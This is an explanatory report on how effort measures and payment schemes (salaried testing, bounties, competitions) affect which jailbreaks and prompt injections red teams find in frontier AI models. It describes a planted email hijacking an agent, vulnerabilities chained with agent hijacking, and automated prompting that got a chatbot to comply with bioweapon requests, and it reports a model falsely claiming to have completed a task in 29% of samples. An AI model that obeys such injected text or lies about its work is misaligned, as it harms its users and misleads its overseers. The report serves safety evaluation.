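# How effort budgets and incentives shape which AI model failures red teams discover

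## What is red teaming, and how are the testers paid?

Red teaming an AI model means trying to make it fail in order to learn how it fails. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their day, red team them before and after release. They also pay for outside help from specialist firms, government institutes and freelance experts, and from anyone who signs up for their public contests.

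The term "red teaming" comes from cybersecurity, where a red team plays the attacker against an organisation's own defences. Its meaning has narrowed in AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* that people now mostly use the term for experimenting with prompts, which is closer to stress testing than to a traditional red-team operation and which anyone can do without seeing the inside of a model.

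### What the testers are trying to do

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a publisher's chatbot is told never to reveal how a detective novel ends, and a reader finds a wording that makes it name the murderer. The jailbreak is narrow if the wording works only for that novel, and universal if it works for the publisher's whole catalogue. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes the same distinction and adds a "minor" class for jailbreaks that only unlock requests the safeguards block out of caution. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

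Tests differ in how many forbidden requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. In the bounty described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it had to draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. A public demonstration that followed used eight questions. Four participants got through all eight, but Anthropic accepted only one of the jailbreaks as universal and called another borderline, partly because its finder had to rework it for some questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that would get five biology questions answered. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research group FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas of misuse. A jailbreak that worked on eight of ten requests in one area would meet that standard,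 but would not have qualified as universal in Anthropic's bounty.

Prompt injection is an attack on the user of an AI agent, a model that can act through tools such as an email account or a web browser. Agents read a lot of material written by strangers, and a stranger can hide instructions in it that the agent follows against its user's wishes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this kind of attack agent hijacking in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

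Developers defend a model partly by training it to refuse harmful requests and partly by adding separate systems around it. One such system is a safety classifier, which automatically detects and blocks harmful requests or answers. In Anthropic's example, a classifier should allow a recipe for mustard but block one for mustard gas. Classifiers sometimes block harmless content and miss harmful content, and Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Classifiers also change what a test measures, so readers need to know whether the testers attacked the model with or without them. On one set of 10,000 automated attacks, a Claude model alone blocked 14%, while the same model with classifiers blocked more than 95%.

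The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. If a hundred tries at the publisher's chatbot yield three endings, the rate is 3%. The result depends on the choice of denominator. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 for judging and succeeded with 8,648. That is 3.2% of attempts, the figure the researchers use, or 12.8% of submissions. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the share of harmful requests that succeed within a fixed number of attempts, which can rise but not fall as more attempts are allowed.

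### Three ways to pay for a search

In a paid engagement, the developer or a government pays people for their time, whether they are employees, contractors or official evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such terms and includes excerpts from contracts. OpenAI distinguishes these outside assessments from red teaming, by which it means stress-testing particular safeguards, but it pays for them on the same basis, and the fee never depends on the result. A bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for findings that meet stated conditions. A competition is a time-limited contest that ranks testers for prizes, such as the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, which the security company Gray Swan ran in 2025 with money from the UK AI Security Institute and three developers. The table compares one example of each.

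| | Paid engagement: OpenAI's outside assessments | Bounty: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology programme | Competition: Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | The work itself, whatever it turns up | The first universal jailbreak earns $25,000; OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial wins | Number of successful attacks, rank and speed, from a pool of $171,800 |
| Who may take part | Organisations and experts that OpenAI engages | Invited specialists and applicants who pass vetting | Anyone who registers |
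| Access | Public or production-ready models by default; where needed, early versions, models with fewer safeguards, or the model's reasoning | GPT-5.5 in one desktop product | Anonymous models with simulated tools, through a web page |
| When the search stops | When the agreed work ends | At a closing date | At a closing date, after four weekly waves of new targets |
| Who judges a finding | The assessors, with OpenAI checking factual accuracy | OpenAI | Automated judges, with appeals to experts from UK and US government institutes |
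| Who may publish | The assessors, once OpenAI approves the text | Nobody freely: a non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, answers and findings | Participants, from 30 days after the end |

The payment rules differ most over rediscovery, which is when someone independently finds a flaw that another person has already found. OpenAI's biology bounty promises its main reward to the first finder only, so a second person with the same jailbreak has little reason to report it. Gray Swan counted a success once for each participant, model and target behaviour, so fifty people who broke the same model in the same way could all score.

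Other organisers have rewarded different things. The contest reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) paid $200 to whoever found the shortest successful prompt for each challenge, which gave testers a reason to keep working on a challenge after someone had solved it. In an OpenAI contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, a panel of experts scored novelty and reproducibility as well as the severity and breadth of the harm, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A public bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March accepts prompt injections that work at least half the time and excludes jailbreaks, which the company leaves to private campaigns. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

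These labels are loose, and some programmes fit more than one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a three-week event on prompt injection with large prizes as a "bug bounty", although it has a closing date, like a competition. Anthropic's 2025 demonstration opened without a prize, and Anthropic added cash rewards two days later.

Testers in any of the three arrangements may also use automated testing, in which software generates the attacks, unless the rules forbid it. Gray Swan's rules forbade it in 2025. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attacks on a set of challenges. Automation generally did better on tasks that required systematic exploration, while people working by hand sometimes did better on tasks that required a new idea.

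### Measuring effort

Effort means the resources used in a search for failures. Testers report it in hours, attempts, money or computation, and each measure has different flaws. The choice of unit matters because it can change the shape of a discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct failures found against the effort spent.

Hours are the most familiar unit of effort, and they are usually estimated. For its 2025 demonstration, Anthropic reports about 3,700 hours from the 339 people who got past at least one question, and more than 10,000 hours from all 13,960 users. The company's earlier bounty drew an estimated 3,000 hours or more from 183 "active" participants, or roughly 16 hours each over two months. Active participants had made at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

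Attempts are easier to count. But *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that, under the standard success rate, an attack that works on the first query counts the same as one that uses up the whole budget. The size of the budget can also affect which attack looks stronger. He and colleagues tested two automated methods, TAP and Best-of-N, against a small open model. With five attempts per request, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5%. With a hundred, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

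Money can mean the reward offered, the amount the organiser spends, or the amount an attacker would need, and these may differ widely. In its first bounty, Anthropic offered $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which attracted those 3,000 hours but produced no winner. FAR.AI estimates the third amount, the cost to break, which is what an attacker must spend to find a working universal jailbreak with a stated method. The estimate depends on the method, and for random search through a set of known techniques, Timm and colleagues put it at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

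Measuring computation in floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps) puts the work of the attacking and target models on one scale. He and colleagues object that outsiders cannot know the figure for a closed commercial model. They add that attacks using the same amount of computation may differ greatly in how much they interact with the target, which is what a developer's abuse monitoring can notice.

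None of these units allows for skill. The 405 people whom Anthropic invited to its first bounty ranged, by their own account in the *Constitutional Classifiers* paper (2025), from newcomers to full-time bounty hunters, and an hour of either adds the same amount to the total. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their contest's results. Conventional security testing shows the same spread even among professionals. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), each person found between 3 and 13 valid flaws in the same environment, and active time did not correlate with success. (The researchers measured active time by typing, which leaves out reading and thinking.)

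FAR.AI's figures indicate how much expertise raises the success rate per attempt. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations of techniques (6%) proved universal, compared with 385 of 500 combinations put together by experts (77%). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% for random combinations and 46% for the experts' combinations.

Testers' progress also depends on their working conditions. In Anthropic's demonstration, an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic notes that a real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. Participants therefore probably made more progress per hour than a real attacker would.

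### What "nothing found" can mean

The failures a red team reports depend on both the model and how the testers searched, and searches vary widely. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some organisers paid a fixed fee, some offered prizes and some appealed to the testers' concern for AI safety. The researchers conclude that results reported without the testers' instructions are "uninterpretable". The same is true of results reported without the testers' hours, skill and payment terms.

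The problem is worst when testers find nothing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams attacked Claude Fable 5's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" before its release in June 2026, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The statement doesn't break those hours down by tester or by access. Three days after the release, a report from Amazon researchers of a much narrower jailbreak, which Anthropic classes as minor, led the government to restrict the model. The two findings are compatible, because a search that finds no universal jailbreak may still miss many narrow ones.

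Even a fully described search leaves residual risk, the chance that failures remain after testing stops. FAR.AI's random search also found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but it could have missed some, so Timm and colleagues report only a lower bound on the cost of finding one. If a thousand random draws all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence. The kit allows more than 100 million combinations, so if the draws sampled them evenly, roughly 300,000 working jailbreaks could have gone undetected. The 500 combinations that experts assembled also failed, which makes so high a number less plausible, but the experts did not choose at random, so we can't use the same formula to calculate how much less plausible.

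## What do testers who are paid for their time find?

Testers who are paid for their time can follow slow and uncertain leads, and hold on to a partial result until they find something to combine it with, because they are paid whatever they find. A bounty hunter who spends a week on a flaw that turns out to be harmless earns nothing for that week.

In July 2025, a team from CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team found two software vulnerabilities but at first thought the product's other defences would stop attackers from exploiting them. After more analysis, the team got past those defences by combining the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer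 systems the agent could access and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A scheme that pays only for working attacks would probably have paid nothing for the vulnerabilities when the team still thought them useless, and a bounty hunter might well have moved on.

Developers also give these testers access that the public doesn't have. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on its safeguards against biological misuse. It gave AISI its internal rules on biological misuse, the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, unreleased prototypes, and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack the others separately, and disabled the system that bans accounts. The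 two teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Its findings included universal jailbreaks against the monitoring models and configuration mistakes that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI notes that a malicious user without this access and expertise would find some of these failures much harder to reach, so a long list of findings from privileged testers may overstate what outsiders could do.

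However, the client usually chooses the questions. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, "universal" meant that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cybersecurity queries OpenAI had supplied. For the biological tests, OpenAI provided some of the prompts and grading rubrics. Other rubrics came from experts but followed OpenAI's classification of biological risks. A tester who noticed a failure outside that classification might have had no way to score it.

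The release date also limits the search. Four private organisations got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them, but AISI could not verify the final setup before the launch because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

Clients often control publication as well, as OpenAI does with its outside assessors. AISI is a public body, but at first it too shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

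### How long the UK institute's experts need

AISI's results are unusually informative because the institute reports how long its experts needed as well as whether they succeeded. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (late 2025) defines a jailbreak as universal if it works across a range of malicious requests and draws out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The institute's testers found one in every system they tested. The table shows further figures from *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) by Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, alongside results for two later OpenAI models.

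| System | Forbidden requests | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems released six months apart | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, using a public attack | AISI |
| Later of the two | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours, using a new attack | AISI |
| One unnamed model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes | Davies |
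| Recent models from different providers | Biological misuse | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours | Davies |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber misuse | Often "within hours", in every round of testing | OpenAI |

The first two rows give AISI's headline figure, a fortyfold increase in expert time between models released six months apart. But the ten minutes were spent finding and applying an attack that somebody had already published, whereas the seven hours included inventing a new one. The later model presumably resisted the attacks then in circulation, which is progress, but the ratio would probably have been smaller if nobody had published a working attack on the earlier model. The ratio also comes from a single pair of models, which AISI offers as an example. AISI adds that its measure of compliance does not capture whether the answers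 were accurate or usable by a novice.

Within one model, the gap between biological misuse and other harms was thirtyfold, nearly as wide as the gap between the two generations. Whether a tester judged that model well defended or easy to break would therefore depend on which harms they tested. Davies attributes the difference to the companies' decision to invest in defences for a narrow set of requests. Greater capability alone does not seem to make models much safer. When AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

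It is tempting to read the table downwards and conclude that progress stopped, since experts needed seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026. The later figures are for cyber misuse, though, and the seven hours were for biology, the area that developers defend most heavily. The attackers have also changed. Davies reports that every time defenders made progress, his team built more sophisticated attacks, so six hours of work in 2026 may represent a much stronger defence than six hours did a year earlier. He calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says that the team is working on better ones. (On Claude Fable 5, the institute needed hours for a jailbreak in single exchanges and days to extend it to agents, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).)

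Measuring effort in expert time also leaves out the work that machines do. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts try to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot. When it refused, they used custom software to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. The experts' hours on such a test don't include the computation or, presumably, the time spent building the software, and an attacker without those tools would need longer.

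An attacker who had to avoid notice would also need longer than the times in the table. By the end of its 2025 work with OpenAI, AISI found that developing a universal attack on the full system set off many moderation flags. AISI could continue because OpenAI had disabled its bans, but an ordinary user would probably have lost the account. The times in the table are best read as what a skilled, well-equipped team needs under favourable conditions.

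### What company teams and contractors report

Microsoft's in-house red team works on whole products as well as models, and it reports a wider range of failures. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues describe five cases from more than 80 operations. The team got hazardous content out of a model that reads images, tested whether a language model could automate scams, examined how a chatbot answered users in distress, and looked for gender bias in an image generator. In the fifth case, they found an outdated component in a video-processing application, a conventional security flaw that had little to do with the model.

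The case of the distressed user shows that salaried testers have an advantage even when the task isn't to break safeguards. They can spend part of their time working out what a bad answer would be, whereas a bounty has to state in advance what counts as a finding. Few people could write such a rule for a conversation with someone in distress.

OpenAI's in-house search for jailbreaks relies heavily on automation. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of A100 graphics processor time to look for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards' blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks, and it solved none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

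AISI tested the same model in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, including some that let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI gives no CyberGym score for these jailbreaks, so we can't say how much stronger they were than its own best attack. But AISI's experts often needed only hours to find one, which suggests that a very large automated search had missed many attacks that skilled people could find.

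The contractors' results are harder to interpret because OpenAI mostly reports what happened to the findings. In the biological testing of GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that experts who kept trying could make the model itself fail, but that a separate classifier caught the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. In the final configuration, the safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from the biology and cybersecurity campaigns. For GPT-5.6, the four private organisations combined manual and automated attacks for more than a month, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before launch. It doesn't give the number of findings in either case. Blocking every reported jailbreak is reassuring about those jailbreaks, but the remaining risk depends on how many the testers missed.

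Published accounts seldom give both hours and findings, so the figures below are not enough to draw a discovery curve. OpenAI reports that its 2025 biological testing took more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns, but not what the testers found. For AISI's part in the work, OpenAI gives the number of reports but not the hours. AISI says that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new universal jailbreaks.

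Four private organisations tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards as contractors before OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI, none of them found a jailbreak that met the company's criteria. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, described Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous family.

The model's improvement probably explains part of this. On a fixed set of jailbreaks aimed at high-risk biology, Astra resisted 97.3% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol only 5.8%. On the cyber set, the figures were 91.5% and 59.0%. But the criteria were also demanding. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model able to do the task well. For cybersecurity, OpenAI judged that ability with a benchmark of exploit development. A jailbreak that worked for only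 one request, or that made the model worse at the task, could fail to meet these criteria.

OpenAI's own automated search of the same model did find new jailbreaks that got it to help develop exploits, and the company then took measures against them. OpenAI does not say whether these jailbreaks would have met the contractors' criteria, but if so, the contractors missed them. Different access may explain the difference in results, since much of OpenAI's internal testing used the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, while the contractors got feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked them.

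### How independent are paid testers?

A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason not to embarrass the client, and confidentiality makes it hard for others to check its work. OpenAI's system cards lend some support to this concern. They don't name the private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI describes these organisations as long-standing partners, many of whose testers have developed their techniques over successive launches.

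OpenAI presents hiring the same testers again as an advantage because they already know its policies, models and safeguards. This plausibly makes them more efficient, but efficient testers are not necessarily independent. Familiarity may even narrow the search if a team keeps refining methods that have worked before and neglects those it has never tried.

The wish for repeat business should push contractors to find more flaws to report privately to the developer. Before a release, the developer can still fix a flaw quietly, and hearing about a jailbreak from a contractor does it much less harm than reading about it in a newspaper. A firm that reports nothing, and then sees strangers break the model in its first week, is unlikely to be hired again. The pressure is different for public statements. The developer benefits from being able to state in a system card that outside experts found nothing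 serious, and the experts may need its permission to qualify that statement. A developer close to a launch may also not want findings that it cannot fix in time.

Government testers avoid the problem of fees. Britain has backed AISI with £360 million, and the institute has about 100 employees, according to The New York Times. CAISI will receive about $10 million this year. AISI staff below senior leadership earn up to £145,000, and many turned down far larger offers from AI companies. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute.

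The institute depends on developers for access. It has no regulatory power, its agreement with OpenAI is voluntary, and it receives no information about how the leading models are trained. A developer that disliked its results could presumably stop cooperating. The newspaper also reports that the institute keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain companies and government agencies. The AISI trends report is not intended to compare specific models or developers, so readers can't tell whose model was broken in ten minutes.

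Even so, developers do publish unwelcome results. The OpenAI system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI broke the cyber safeguards in every round and expects more testing to find similar jailbreaks. The GPT-5.5 card reports that AISI failed to verify the final safeguards. These passages are good evidence that a tester with privileged access can disagree with a developer in the developer's own report. They are weaker evidence that contractors can, because OpenAI does not pay AISI's staff.

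For private organisations, the closest evidence comes from outside assessments of a model's behaviour, which OpenAI normally pays for. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI published both figures in a system card that also included a warning from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that it remained uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around the model's safeguards. So private assessors can report bad news and have it published, but we can't tell from these cases whether OpenAI would publish a contractor's warning that a safeguard was not ready for launch.

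A direct test would compare what a contractor and a tester with no financial tie to the developer found in the same model, given the same access and the same number of hours. The pre-launch testing of GPT-5.6 came close to this. AISI and the four private organisations all attacked the model, and all could see the safety monitor's reasoning and how the classifiers labelled their attempts. But OpenAI didn't publish the hours or the number of findings for either group, so we can't tell whether the contractors found less than AISI did.

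## What do bounties find, and do larger rewards change it?

A bounty pays nothing for an unsuccessful search, so a hunter has to judge in advance whether a search is worth the time. That depends on the chance of getting paid (p), the reward (R), the hours the search will take (h) and what an hour is worth to the hunter (w). A hunter who cares only about money will start if p × R is greater than h × w.

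A bounty hunter who values an hour at $100 and expects to search for 100 hours, the time one finder spent on a universal jailbreak in an Anthropic bounty, would put in $10,000 worth of time. That is worthwhile for a $25,000 prize only if the chance of winning is above 40%, and for a $50,000 prize only if it is above 20%. If only the first finder is paid, the chance of winning also depends on how many others are searching. If five equally good hunters would all succeed eventually, each has a one-in-five chance of being first. A larger prize may attract more hunters, which lowers each one's chance of winning and offsets part of the increase in expected reward.

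### Partial failures and all-or-nothing prizes

Suppose a developer pays only for a jailbreak that gets all eight of its forbidden questions answered, and a hunter has managed seven. If the eighth looks out of reach, the hunter does best to stop, because writing up the seven would take more time and earn nothing. If the eighth looks possible, the hunter has a reason to keep quiet for now, since the developer might fix the weakness before the search is finished. A hunter who expects from the start to get at most seven won't begin. The developer receives no report in any of these cases, and unless it studies its logs, it can't tell a hunter who got seven answers from one who got none.

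OpenAI's biology bounty comes close to this. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get ten biology and chemistry questions answered with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI might also make smaller awards for partial wins, at its discretion. Hunters can't know in advance how much a discretionary award will be, so it probably does little to encourage work on partial failures, though it may persuade someone who has already found one to report it.

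Developers have a reason to concentrate bounty money on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic argues in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many questions in a row and would be unable to check them. A jailbreak that works on only two or three questions is much less useful to them. But the paper also notes that people can combine jailbreaks, so a developer that hears only about universal ones may not know how many partial ones are already circulating.

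### Anthropic's first two tests

In 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for "novel, universal jailbreak attacks" on safeguards that the company had not yet released. The payment rose with the number of questions answered. Hunters sent in 113 reports, and Anthropic paid $95,000 even though nobody got all ten questions answered with one jailbreak.

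Anthropic usually gives a cautious figure of "over 3,000 hours" for this bounty. Its central estimate for the 183 active participants is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It calibrated the estimate with self-reported hours, which may make it too high. Excluding the nearly $3,000 that Anthropic paid for survey responses, participants earned about $20 an hour on average, or between $12 and $28 across the interval.

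Anthropic learned a good deal from the partial failures. It analyzed 85 reports after removing invalid, off-topic and superseded ones. In nine of them, the model answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In no report did it answer more than five with the full detail. The hardest question was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so a different choice of questions could have made the same system look much stronger or weaker. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a mistake in its own setup, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Most of the people who sent these reports would have had little reason to do so under an all-or-nothing prize.

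A drawback of paying by the question was that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the automatic grader. Their answers matched its checklist but would have been much less useful to somebody making a weapon. Anthropic concluded that attackers target the weakest component, which here was the scoring. The hunters also qualified for payment once they provided half the detail, so they had no financial reason to look for anything stronger.

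The public challenge of February 2025 came out differently. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and then four teams did so in the last two. If Anthropic had closed the challenge on the fifth day, it would have reported that nobody had broken the system. One team used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the remaining two teams passed with several separate jailbreaks. (HackerOne runs bounty programmes for other companies, including this one.)

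The four teams shared $55,000, or about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours that Anthropic attributes to 339 participants. On the third day, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It decided only afterwards to pay the other two teams, so participants could have expected only the advertised $30,000, or about $8 an hour. Almost everyone earned nothing, so many participants must have had other motives, such as curiosity or reputation.

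The two tests took a similar number of hours, so it is tempting to credit the second one's success to its slightly larger top prize. But too much else had changed:

| | First bounty, 2024 | Public challenge, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 405 invited people, of whom 183 were active | Anyone |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
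| Feedback | For most of the programme, one retry after learning which answers had passed | An automatic grader, which participants could use repeatedly |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |

The safeguards also differed. Those in the first bounty would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a usable product. Anthropic then developed a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, and the demonstration appears to have used something close to it. More permissive safeguards and faster feedback would probably have made a universal jailbreak easier to find, whatever the reward.

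### From four universal jailbreaks to none

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for a bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with updated classifiers. It invited earlier participants back and took new applications, then moved the participants to Claude Opus 4 later that month. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) reports what hunters found in four versions of the safeguards, which seem to include those from these programmes. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, and universal if it got all eight answered that way.

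| Safeguards | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, universal | High-risk jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The finders of the four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. A finder paid the $25,000 maximum for that much work would earn more than $900 an hour, but the typical participant in the bounty earns little or nothing.

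Anthropic emphasises the result in the last row. In an estimated 1,736 hours, hunters found one high-risk jailbreak in the production version, after 30 hours of work, and no universal one. This is encouraging, but one success is very little to base a rate on. At the two-stage version's rate, we would expect 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and hunters would find one or none by chance almost half the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger, because these figures treat the attempts as independent, which they aren't. The bounty alone is therefore not enough to establish that the production version was stronger than the one before it.

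Hunters made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's empty result therefore depended on the people it attracted and the work they thought worthwhile, as well as on the strength of the safeguards.

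For the last two versions, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for those that answered fewer questions. It also added 5% for each answer that reached three-quarters of the unprotected model's detail, which gave hunters a reason to continue past the halfway mark. Smaller payments for partial successes could have led hunters to stop reporting them. There is no sign of that in the high-risk rate, which stayed at 0.9 per 100,000 attempts, but Anthropic had also replaced the classifiers and half the questions. Its top reward more than doubled between 2024 and 2026, but it never changed the reward while keeping everything else the same.

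### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI kept its top reward at $25,000 for a year while it changed the task. OpenAI (2025) opened the first round in July 2025 for ChatGPT Agent, and the GPT-5 round followed with the same prizes. For the GPT-5.5 round in April 2026, OpenAI cut the number of questions from ten to five and dropped the $10,000 prize for a team that used several prompts, so only discretionary awards remained for anything short of a universal jailbreak.

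Reducing the number of questions a prompt must work on can matter as much as raising the prize. Suppose a good prompt has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others. It would work on all ten of ten questions about 11% of the time, and on all five of five questions about 33% of the time. For a hunter with such a prompt, halving the questions would roughly triple the expected payment, while doubling the prize would only double it. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because a prompt that works on one biology question probably works on similar ones.

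In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the prize to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes, and participants can't say because they sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI may have raised the prize because nobody had come close and it wanted more people to try, or because participants had succeeded and it wanted to keep them. So outsiders can't use the bounty to judge how a larger reward affects what people find.

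### What happened when Google tripled its top reward

The best evidence on reward size comes from conventional software. In July 2024, Google raised the payments in its main bounty programme, which had hardly changed since 2013. The maximum for flaws in its most important systems went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important systems stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal records to compare the bugs that hunters reported before and after the change. The data cover 957 distinct security bugs reported by 487 people in 2023 and 2024. For comparison, the paper uses 367 bugs reported by 199 people in two other Google programmes whose posted rewards did not change.

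They express the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment per bug. With an elasticity of 1, a 50% rise in the payment goes with 50% more bugs. Below 1, the number of bugs grows more slowly than the payment.

The total number of bugs per month rose by 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3, while the average payment rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175. That gives an elasticity of 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.45. On these averages, Google's monthly bill grew from about $53,000 to about $202,000. Each additional bug therefore cost roughly $11,500, which would have been poor value if Google had only wanted more bugs.

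The mix of bugs also changed. Wang and colleagues used three markers of a valuable report. Tier is the importance of the affected system, severity is how bad the flaw is, and "high merit" marks a report of exceptional quality.

| Type of report | Change in monthly number | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | Up by 3.0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High merit | Up by 3.2, from 1.5 to 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
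| High or critical severity | Up by 5.5, from 9.9 to 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |

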